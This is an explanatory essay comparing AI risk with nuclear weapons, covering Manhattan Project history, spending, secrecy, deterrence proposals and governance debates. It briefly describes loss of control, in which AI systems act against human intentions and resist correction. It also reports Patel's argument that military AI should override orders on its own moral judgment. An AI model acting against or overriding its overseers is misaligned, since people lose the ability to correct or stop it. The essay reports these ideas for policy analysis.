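# The nuclear analogy for AI risk, and whether AI governance must wait for a catastrophe

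## What is being compared when AI is likened to the atomic bomb?

The nuclear analogy for AI compares advanced artificial intelligence to nuclear technology. Some people who use it mean the atomic bomb, as a danger to whole societies. Others mean the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, or the agencies and treaties through which governments later tried to contain it. Scientists, company heads and officials all use the analogy, often to support opposite policies.

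### Frontier AI and the risks people ascribe to it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, the leading ones come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To train a model, a developer feeds it huge quantities of text, images and computer code, and a program adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its output improves. Nobody writes the rules the model ends up following, so even its makers often cannot explain or predict its behaviour. Training takes a lot of compute (chips and computing capacity), which is expensive. The finished model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

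Early users of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, mostly typed questions and read the answers. Current models also work as agents, pursuing a goal set by the user through many steps, such as writing software, running it and fixing the errors. Much of the nuclear comparison concerns superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in practically every intellectual task, rather than these models. This complicates the comparison because the AI side of it is partly a forecast.

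People ascribe several kinds of danger to AI, and a comparison with the bomb may fit one kind but not another. One kind is misuse, in which a person does harm with a model that works as its makers intended. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, market manipulation and the spread of false information. The developer decides to release the model, and other people later cause the harm.

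Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. This can happen without a malicious user. In the worst case, humanity does not survive, which is what "extinction from AI" usually means.

AI could also make war between states more likely. Armed forces may involve it in decisions about weapons, including nuclear weapons, or a government that fears falling behind may attack before a rival's lead becomes decisive. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that when researchers at King's College London had language models play out international crises, the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. But simulated crises are very different from real launch decisions, and the same commentary treats the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons as a distraction from more realistic threats.

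Finally, harm may accumulate without any single event that would be called a disaster. Fabricated material could fill public debate, institutions could come to depend on poorly overseen systems, and people could gradually lose their say. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to the usual comparison with sudden nuclear war but still uses a nuclear analogy, likening present-day AI to nuclear winter, the long cold that smoke from burning cities could cause.

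### A short nuclear chronology

The history from which people draw their lessons fits mostly into thirty years.

- **1938:** In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find that uranium bombarded with neutrons yields much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explain the result as fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, which releases a great deal of energy.
- **1939:** Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard. The two warn that uranium could make a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb possible, and that Germany may be interested.
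- **1942–45:** The US Army runs the Manhattan Project. In July 1945 its scientists set off the first atomic explosion, in the desert of New Mexico.
- **August 1945:** The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since.
- **1957:** Governments found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.
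- **1968:** The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the states that have them promise to share peaceful technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. Non-proliferation, more generally, is policy meant to stop a dangerous technology from spreading.

### From "thinking machines" to "Manhattan Project 2"

The literary scholar Tobias Wilke traces comparisons between computers and the atomic bomb back to the 1950s. The earliest case in his *KI, die Bombe* (2023) is from 1955, when the German philosopher Max Bense wrote that the decisive technical event of the age was the construction of the great calculating machines, not the invention of the atomic bomb. Bense thought the bomb threatened people from outside, whereas the machines would enter every part of social and intellectual life. This contrast between a weapon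 and a technology that spreads everywhere remains a leading objection to the analogy.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closer to today's warnings. In a chapter on learning machines that he added to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, he discussed their use in a war with atomic weapons and raised the possibility of such machines one day turning against their makers. AI and the bomb also have a historical connection that doesn't depend on any likeness between them. John von Neumann made calculations for the first bomb at Los Alamos and soon afterwards worked out the basic design that most computers still follow.

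The nuclear comparison came back with each new wave of computing. In 1995, as the web was opening to the public, the French philosopher Paul Virilio spoke on television of an "information bomb" that would follow the atomic one, and he later wanted international precautions modelled on nuclear deterrence. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In 2019 Bill Gates called AI and nuclear technology rare examples of technologies "that are both promising and dangerous", a remark cited in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

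The comparison became common after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2023 the *New York Times* published a quiz asking readers to guess whether anonymous quotations were about AI or nuclear weapons. Wilke points out that the comparison mixed two ideas. In the first, AI becomes part of the bomb because armed forces build it into the control of nuclear weapons. In the second, AI is like the bomb, or worse, because it could destroy humanity through its own actions. Only the second is an analogy, since the first is a claim about military equipment that could be true even if AI and nuclear weapons had nothing else in common.

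Two documents from May 2023 gave the analogy its present standing. In one, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. The proposal applied only above a high threshold of capability or compute. They thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies, so the nuclear comparison applied only to future systems.

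Eight days later the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Read strictly, the statement compares only priorities, so a signatory could agree with it and still deny that AI and nuclear war work alike in any respect. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further in the press release. He said that AI scientists needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed, and that the world's cooperation against nuclear war showed how much effort AI would require.

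Wilke is suspicious of the warnings because the heads of large technology firms were setting their tone, and a warning that one's product rivals the atomic bomb also advertises the product. That is a fair point about motives, but many of the academic signatories had nothing to sell, and motives have no bearing on whether the comparison is sound.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor the security side of relations with China, used the same history to argue for a race. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to and acquiring artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which marks national priority in the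 allocation of industrial goods. All twelve members voted for the report. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most writers would call that superintelligence, so the Commission was proposing a race for nearly the same technology that OpenAI's leaders had wanted international inspectors to monitor.

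On 28 February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. He said the country was "at the start of Manhattan Project 2" and had to win this race as it had won the earlier one, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. Photographs in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* show Greg Brockman beside him. Less than two years before, Brockman had put his name to the call for an atomic-style inspectorate. One can want both to win a race and to have rules for it, but the two aims are in tension. The work at the event was quite different from building a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) reports that more than a thousand government scientists tried out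 AI models on research problems.

That November President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Department of Energy to assemble computing power, federal scientific data and AI agents on one platform and apply them to problems in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear energy. It compares the two efforts only in urgency and ambition. The Genesis Mission is meant to use AI for science, whereas the Commission had wanted a programme to acquire AGI.

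People who warn about AI and people who want to be first to build it both invoke the atomic bomb, but the first group points to the weapon and the attempts to control it, while the second points to the Manhattan Project and the victory. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks such choices are seldom neutral. He observes that people talk much more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that they tend to pick historical parallels with reassuring endings. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) focuses more on the bomb's builders than on the weapon, to understand why scientists keep building something that they themselves think could wipe out humanity.

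### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. Here the source is nuclear technology and the target is AI. The argument has this form: the source has features A, B and C and had outcome X; the target also has A, B and C; therefore the target will probably have X too. Its strength depends on whether A, B or C helped cause X in the source case, and whether the target has some other feature that would make X less likely, much more than on how many features the cases share.

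The analogy can support a reasonable argument about inputs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and because few states can make either on an industrial scale, governments that control the supply can influence who gets a bomb. Training a frontier model takes advanced chips, which few manufacturers can make, so governments that control the chips can probably influence who trains such a model. This inference has some basis because the scarcity that gives governments influence in the nuclear case also exists for AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept this part of the analogy but reject most of the rest. They also point out that controlling chips does little to prevent a finished model from spreading once its developer has openly released it.

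Eminent scientists created both the atomic bomb and modern AI, and some in each group came to dread what they had made. That likeness is real, but it is a poor reason to expect countries to hold back from using AI as they have held back from using atomic bombs in war since 1945. The scientists' dread is not what has prevented the bomb's use. Historians usually credit fear of retaliation and a taboo that grew up around nuclear weapons, and neither applies to a product that people use at work every day.

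A feature of AI can matter for one conclusion and be irrelevant to another. AI is a general-purpose technology, one that people use across the whole economy, as they use electricity. That matters a great deal to whether governments could confine it to a few licensed sites, but not to whether an AI system could cause mass deaths. Klyman and Piliero present a table of ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons. They conclude that the differences matter more, because the ones they stress (no sharp line between civil and military AI, many private developers, software that spreads easily) bear directly on stopping proliferation, the policy in question. A reader who cared only about the size of the danger could reach a different conclusion from the same table.

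### What researchers take from nuclear history

For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a systematic literature review, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University's peace and conflict department searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work, using terms such as "nonproliferation", "IAEA" and "artificial intelligence", and then followed up the reference lists. Hatz included texts that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain to address it. The review excluded work that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to cover AI weapons. Hatz sorted the remaining 43 studies by the problem they address.

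One set of studies concerns the early development of a transformative technology. Several focus on the seven years between the discovery of fission and the first test, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had one, because researchers who expect far more powerful AI soon see themselves in a similar position. The lessons drawn from this period differ. Grace (2015) examined Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret and judged their success limited or ambiguous at best. Ord (2022) looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not rely on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the last moment, because rivals would be close behind.

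Work on international security borrows from deterrence theory. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction." Under this version, states would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their AI infrastructure. Stafford and colleagues (2022) built a model that combines an arms race with a race for patents. In their model, spending on safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

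Many studies deal with international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is both the favourite model and the most heavily criticised one. The rest concern safety rules within a single country, and draw on the licensing of nuclear power plants, the reporting of accidents and near misses, and the special liability laws for reactor operators. Hatz finds these domestic studies fairly optimistic about what regulators can reuse.

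Researchers use nuclear history in three ways, none of which requires AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and strategic stability, which help them state more exactly where AI differs. They draw cautionary lessons, for example from the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in an American advantage. They also gain a wider sense of what governments might consider, since statesmen once seriously discussed handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. On this view, critics who list differences between AI and the bomb are answering a claim of close similarity that much of the research does not make.

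That defence holds best for concepts and for political imagination. A concept can be useful wherever it came from, and an old proposal can embolden people whether or not it would work today. The defence holds less well for cautionary lessons. Some of these do rest on a difference between the two technologies, as Hatz says, such as the finding that nuclear inspection would not transfer to AI because software is easier to hide than uranium. But a researcher who warns that an AI treaty will fail if it freezes one country's lead is making an ordinary argument from analogy, and the warning is only as good as the claim that distrust between rivals sank the 1946 plan and would operate in the same way now. Hatz also reports cautions from the studies themselves: nuclear history happened only once and can't be rerun with one thing changed, and the surviving record may be biased. Because the review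 admitted only work that looked to the nuclear domain for lessons, the 43 studies show how people use the analogy, not whether experts in general think it is a good one.

Critics also reply that politicians do not confine an analogy to its valid uses, and that a loose comparison can imply a policy. "Manhattan Project" suggests a single national effort, a close rival and a finish line, before anyone has shown that AI development has any of these. Gibbons, who calls the nuclear comparison "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press, argues that it is misdirecting AI policy. She grants it one merit, which is that it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation describes the general mechanism, in which metaphors "tame" what is new by tying it to something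 familiar. The essay recalls a foreign-policy debate that centered on whether the situation was more like Munich or more like Korea.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the fullest treatment of this problem in *AI is Like…* (2023), which collects 55 analogies for AI, including fire, the human brain, nuclear fission and first contact with aliens. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) notes that Maas sorts them into five categories by the aspect of AI they emphasise: what it is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what unintended effects it may have. Someone who calls AI a brain and someone who calls it a bomb may therefore not be disagreeing, since one is describing how it works and the other its consequences. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas tells policymakers that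 no such term is strictly right or wrong, but that they should choose carefully because their choice could determine the shape of the policy.

The American documents show that officials have adopted the image of the Manhattan Project, but not that any of them would have decided otherwise without it. In the case of the Genesis Mission, there is a simpler explanation than the analogy. The department in charge traces its national laboratories back to the wartime project, so its officials hardly need an analogy to be reminded of the bomb.

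## Is AI development today like the Manhattan Project?

Officials who call for a new Manhattan Project are mostly thinking of its speed and success. Both owed a lot to an unusual arrangement in which one government wanted a single product and bought all of it.

### One goal and one customer

President Roosevelt tentatively approved work on a bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to manage the work, and General Leslie Groves ran it from September 1942. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. Far bigger plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, made the enriched uranium and the plutonium. Private firms did much of this work, but the government paid for the plants, owned them and took everything they made. DuPont, for example, built and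 ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

Sixty years later, some American politicians wanted a similar project for energy. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for Congress, compares the bomb and the moon landings with three decades of federal energy research. By 2008 the energy programmes had cost more than five times as much as the bomb, adjusted for inflation, and most observers thought them less successful. Stine points to two differences. The bomb and the moon landing were concrete goals, whereas energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted. The government also planned to use the bomb and the spacecraft itself, so it didn't matter whether they would sell.

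On both counts AI development is closer to the energy programmes. Companies say they are working towards AGI, but they define it differently, and no single test could show that one had succeeded, as the explosion in New Mexico did for the bomb. Groves had no usable product until July 1945, because a partly built bomb is useless, whereas an AI company can sell every model it makes on the way to a better one. Those sales give the company a reason to continue that Groves never had, and they lead many people to depend on the product before anyone knows whether later versions will be safe.

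The bomb builders also had a better theory than AI developers have. In July 1941 a British committee called MAUD estimated that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium and was about four times as powerful, so the estimate was good for a device that nobody had built, although the committee underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than 40. Nobody can calculate how much compute superintelligence would take, or whether current methods lead to it, so a government that funded a crash programme to build it would be taking a bigger gamble than Roosevelt did.

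### Money and people

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts American spending on the bomb up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Stine gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Both put the project's peak-year spending at about 0.4 per cent of US GDP.

In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) collected the big technology companies' forecasts of their 2026 capital spending from their results and investor calls.

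| Company | Capital spending expected for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Total | up to about $740 billion |

If US GDP for 2026 is about $32 trillion, $740 billion is 2.3 per cent of it, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. If GDP is a trillion dollars higher or lower, the percentage changes by less than a tenth of a point.

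The two percentages are not strictly comparable. Some of the $740 billion is not spent on AI, since Amazon's total, for example, also covers warehouses. Some of it is spent outside the United States, because the companies build data centres abroad and buy chips made in Asia. But capital spending leaves out most salaries, which the Manhattan Project's total includes, and the table leaves out SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI and expects to spend up to $88 billion. These adjustments would not close the gap, because the share would fall to 0.4 per cent only if less than a fifth of the money went on AI in the United States.

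The Manhattan Project was small relative to American military spending at the time. Ord calculates that the bomb cost as much as nine days of war spending, and less than a third of what the country spent on tanks. By contrast, Quiroz-Gutierrez's total for five companies, $828 billion with SpaceX included, is close to the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year.

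The two efforts divide their money in a similar way. Oak Ridge and Hanford took 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and all the scientific work took 8 per cent. AI companies likewise put enormous sums into buildings, machines and electricity, while they compete for a small number of researchers that more spending cannot quickly increase. The Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, almost one in every thousand Americans. About half a million worked on it at some point, because conditions were bad and many left. Between 6,000 and 10,000 were scientists. No equivalent head count exists for AI, and making one would require deciding whether to include workers such as chip makers in Taiwan and electricians in Texas.

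### What leaked, and how soon

Groves kept the project hidden from nearly all of Congress. The secretary of war discouraged members who asked about it, and in February 1944 congressional leaders in effect agreed to give the War Department whatever money it asked for. AI companies work much more openly. Publicly traded ones must publish what they spend, and customers can try a new model the day it comes out. But the companies keep their training methods secret, and most of the leading ones also keep their models' weights secret.

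Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, studied how well wartime secrecy worked. All five major powers he considers (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union) had a nuclear programme, and all but the Soviet Union spied on the others surprisingly little. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed the Soviets a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, two months after the committee finished it. American scientists learned its contents at about the same time. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

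Attempts at secrecy sometimes revealed information. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had stopped appearing in American journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. On 12 August 1945, Groves released an official report that was meant to leave out the main technical secrets. A sentence about a problem in running reactors was included by mistake, so the editors cut it from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realized from the deletion that the sentence was important.

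Ord estimates from this record that even a group with security as tight as that of Los Alamos could keep its key ideas secret for only about two months to two years. He therefore advises against leaving AI safety work to the last moment. A developer that turned to safety only just before its systems reached general intelligence would have almost no time to work on it before losing its lead.

The inference has a weak point, because stealing the design did not quickly give the Soviet Union a bomb. It had the detailed design in 1945 but did not test a weapon until August 1949, because it lacked uranium, reactors and factories. If chips are to AI what uranium was to the bomb, a developer whose ideas leak might still keep a useful lead. But a thief who copies a model's weights is in a better position than the Soviet Union was, since the weights are the finished product and running a model takes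 far less compute than training it. Ord also concedes that communist sympathisers gave Soviet spies unusual help, and he calls his view that spying will stay effective a guess. His advice on safety would be sound even for a developer with a fairly good chance of keeping its lead, because finding out too late that the lead has gone could do serious harm.

### Why the scientists went on building

The push for an atomic bomb began with fear that Germany might build one. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government on how a bomb might work. They thought it would probably kill many civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But they also thought that Germany might be building one and that no shelter would protect against it. The best reply they could think of was to threaten Germany with the same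 weapon, so they urged the government to start work on one.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but turned out to be mistaken. Germany had started early and had the industry, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the bomb. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, before Groves took charge of the American project, after his advisers had said a bomb would take three or four years. The Allies did not know this. Because they were unsure of German plans, leading American physicists also worried by mid-1943 that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, and they began theoretical work on doing the same. They dropped it when analysis showed that the Germans were unlikely to try.

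Others thought somebody was bound to build the bomb. James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists in the Manhattan Project, came to this view in the spring of 1941. He started taking sleeping pills, and said in 1969 that he had taken them every night since.

Neither of these reasons explains why the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The war with Japan was still going on, and the progress already made had become a reason to continue. The plants were running, and the first test was two months away. Szilard remembered James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

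Historians usually call Joseph Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had come to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and in December he went home. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In 1985 he wrote that the scientists who stayed most often said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He believed most scientists had no moral qualms about the work.

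Other scientists stayed and tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. In June 1945 seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, signed the Franck Report. They proposed that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and ruin the chances of an international agreement to control such weapons. Franck took the report to Washington for the secretary of war. A few days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration seemed likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition, which never reached President Truman, asking him to announce surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them before he used the bomb.

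Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* portrays the scientists as people who foresaw the danger and felt powerless to set limits. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes almost the opposite, that scientists have considerable influence and a corresponding responsibility. Both accounts fit the historical record, but at different times. Szilard helped to start the American programme, and in 1941 the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant rescued it. He flew from Britain to find out why nobody had answered the MAUD report, and discovered that the head of the American committee had filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Once the Army had taken over, scientists could refuse to help, as Rotblat did, but they could no longer decide what happened to the bomb.

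### Do the same reasons move AI developers?

Tallarita, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, thinks some of the crucial motives behind the Manhattan Project also drive AI development. He lists the belief that discovery is unstoppable, the fear that an enemy will get there first, the prestige a state gains, and even well-informed people's inability to believe the worst could happen. He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people are extremely likely to build it.

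There is direct evidence for the first of these. In the 2023 text that called for an inspectorate like the one for atomic energy, OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because technology was already heading towards it. Chadwick had thought much the same about the bomb. OpenAI's leaders also expected enormous benefits, a reason few bomb builders could have given. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a motive for building it even if no rival exists.

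The fear of a rival has changed more. Frisch and Peierls feared one enemy government in wartime. AI companies fear China to some extent, but they also fear each other. Jacob Coxon's career illustrates the fear of other companies (Philbrick, 2026). In 2026 he left OpenAI for Anthropic, which had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, and he trained new models there. He resigned from Anthropic that September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Other researchers told Huo (2026) that the leading companies concentrate too much on racing while safety falls behind. These are critics' accounts, and the executives might describe their own reasons differently.

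Coxon is an obvious counterpart to Rotblat, whose colleagues did not learn why he had gone, but Coxon could speak about why he left. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Coxon's departure led dozens of politicians to call for new safety rules. AI researchers who disagree with their employers can also move to another company, which Groves's physicists could not do, so the researchers' influence has probably lasted longer.

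Tallarita's evidence supports his account of the scientists' motives better than it supports his conclusion. Scientists in several countries were curious, patriotic and afraid of one another, but only the American programme produced a bomb during the war. It also had a huge budget, able managers and some luck. Ord thinks even the Americans would have been very unlikely to finish in time without British help. So people may have been right that somebody would build the bomb eventually, but they were wrong to believe it made no difference whether any particular person or country did. The same could be true of AI, and a delay of several years would be well worth having if safety research made progress in the meantime.

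The German case also suggests a test for anyone who says they build AI only because others will. If that is the real reason, they should stop when the others verifiably stop. When Germany dropped out of the race for the bomb, one scientist, Rotblat, left Los Alamos. This was an imperfect test, because the Allies were still fighting Japan and many at Los Alamos did not know in 1944 what Rotblat knew. But the others kept working even after May 1945, when they all knew that Germany was beaten.

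### Who could order a stop

Roosevelt or Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order. Roosevelt kept decisions about the bomb within a small committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy. No one has that kind of control over AI development. The head of a company can stop that company's work, but other companies will carry on.

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, but she recognizes that the comparison has limits. A launch could kill millions within half an hour, whereas the misuse of an AI model comes later, after a public release, which has no nuclear counterpart. This helps to explain why Gibbons thinks the Manhattan Project is a poor guide. The wartime scientists had one decision to worry about, whether to use the bomb, and they knew who would make it, while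 AI companies decide whether to release models many times a year, usually before anyone knows how people will use them. Gibbons also wants to give the US government space and time to deal with the threats, which is hard to combine with a race to a finish line.

Tooze (2026) objects to the analogy on grounds of ownership and finance. His column *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project", the Arabic version of a Financial Times article) calls the wartime project a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of the private business of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. When the heads of these companies warn of existential risk, people suspect them of wanting rules that would protect their market position, a suspicion Oppenheimer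 never faced.

He adds in his newsletter that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, but stopping AI now might well cause one. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the economist Aleksandar Tomic, who says that if these companies sneeze, "the rest of the market would catch pneumonia". A government considering a halt would have to weigh the effect on millions of people's savings. But because AI projects depend on investors, investors also have a power over AI that nobody outside the government had over the bomb. On 30 October 2026 companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors thought AI spending was getting out of control. If investors refused to lend or invest more, the largest projects would slow down whether or not officials wanted them to.

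Tooze exaggerates the contrast between greedy financiers and "ascetic bombmakers", since large corporations also ran the Manhattan Project's plants. His own account suggests that the arms race of the following decades is a better comparison, because private contractors then worked hard to keep Washington alarmed and spending. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post on the web forum LessWrong about Rhodes's second book, also finds the story of the hydrogen bomb more relevant to the present. By then the United States had a powerful new technology and was scaling it up while competing with a communist rival, and computing power was in short supply.

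### The case for a state-led project

The fullest argument for handing AI to the state comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI before the end of the decade and argued that it should. He reasoned that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, no private company ought to own it, and an elected government with a chain of command is the least bad alternative. He also argued that companies cannot protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence without the government's help, and that only a country with a secure lead could risk pausing for some months to work on safety when the systems became dangerous. He imagined something like the relationship between the Pentagon and its aircraft makers, in which companies would still do much of the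 work.

This is a better argument than the usual appeal to wartime spirit, because it recommends a state project as the way to make a pause possible. Ord expects secrets to be even harder to keep in a commercial setting than in a wartime laboratory, which supports moving the work to a secure government site. But Los Alamos was such a site, and Klaus Fuchs still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The plan also needs a lasting lead, and a visible American crash programme might shorten that lead by persuading China to start its own. Ord thinks that Germany would very likely have expanded its programme in 1942 if it had known about the American one.

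Merging AI developers would also remove a safeguard, since independent companies' systems could help to detect or resist one another's if any went wrong. Congress knew little about the Manhattan Project, which gives little reason to expect careful oversight of another secret programme. Supporters can rightly answer that a modern president would at least have the authority to order a stop. But the Manhattan Project's managers had that authority in May 1945, and they sped up the work even though the original reason for the bomb had disappeared.

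As of December 2026, no publicly known American programme fits the description. The Commission's 2024 proposal to race for AGI came closest, but it was only a recommendation. A government department runs the Genesis Mission, but the mission has no single product comparable to the bomb, and the most capable models still belong to companies that sell them to the public.

A secret AI programme could exist today, as the Manhattan Project did in 1943. To lead the field, however, it would need some of the best researchers and so many chips that chipmakers and investors would notice. In 1940 Soviet physicists found out about the American effort because leading researchers had stopped publishing. Today's AI researchers, by contrast, still change employers and resign in public.

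## Is the danger from AI like the danger from nuclear weapons?

AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons even if a country developed it without anything like the Manhattan Project. The dangers therefore have to be compared separately from how the technologies are developed, and the result depends on which feature of nuclear weapons one considers.

### Who or what does the harm

A deliberate nuclear war has to begin with an order that very few people can give, so a country can guard against a reckless order. Some nuclear states require more than one person to agree to it. Gibbons reports that members of Congress have proposed limiting the American president's sole power to use nuclear weapons first.

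Misuse of AI has no such bottleneck. Once a model is released, millions of people can use it. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a Foreign Affairs essay that Gibbons quotes, describes AI as "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". A government could still borrow the idea of a second key by requiring outside evaluators to agree before each release, but that would check only the company's decision to release the model, not its customers' later decisions about how to use it.

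AI and nuclear weapons are more alike in their risk of accidents. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) uses Petrov to argue that AI systems in armed forces should have some moral sense of their own, because a perfectly obedient one would have passed the warning on. Patel admits that people will disagree about whether an AI's moral sense is a virtue or a misalignment.

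*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current AI makes accidental nuclear war more likely. AI could speed up escalation, reinforce leaders' blind spots and overload them with information during a crisis. This danger depends on the existence of nuclear weapons, whether or not AI resembles them.

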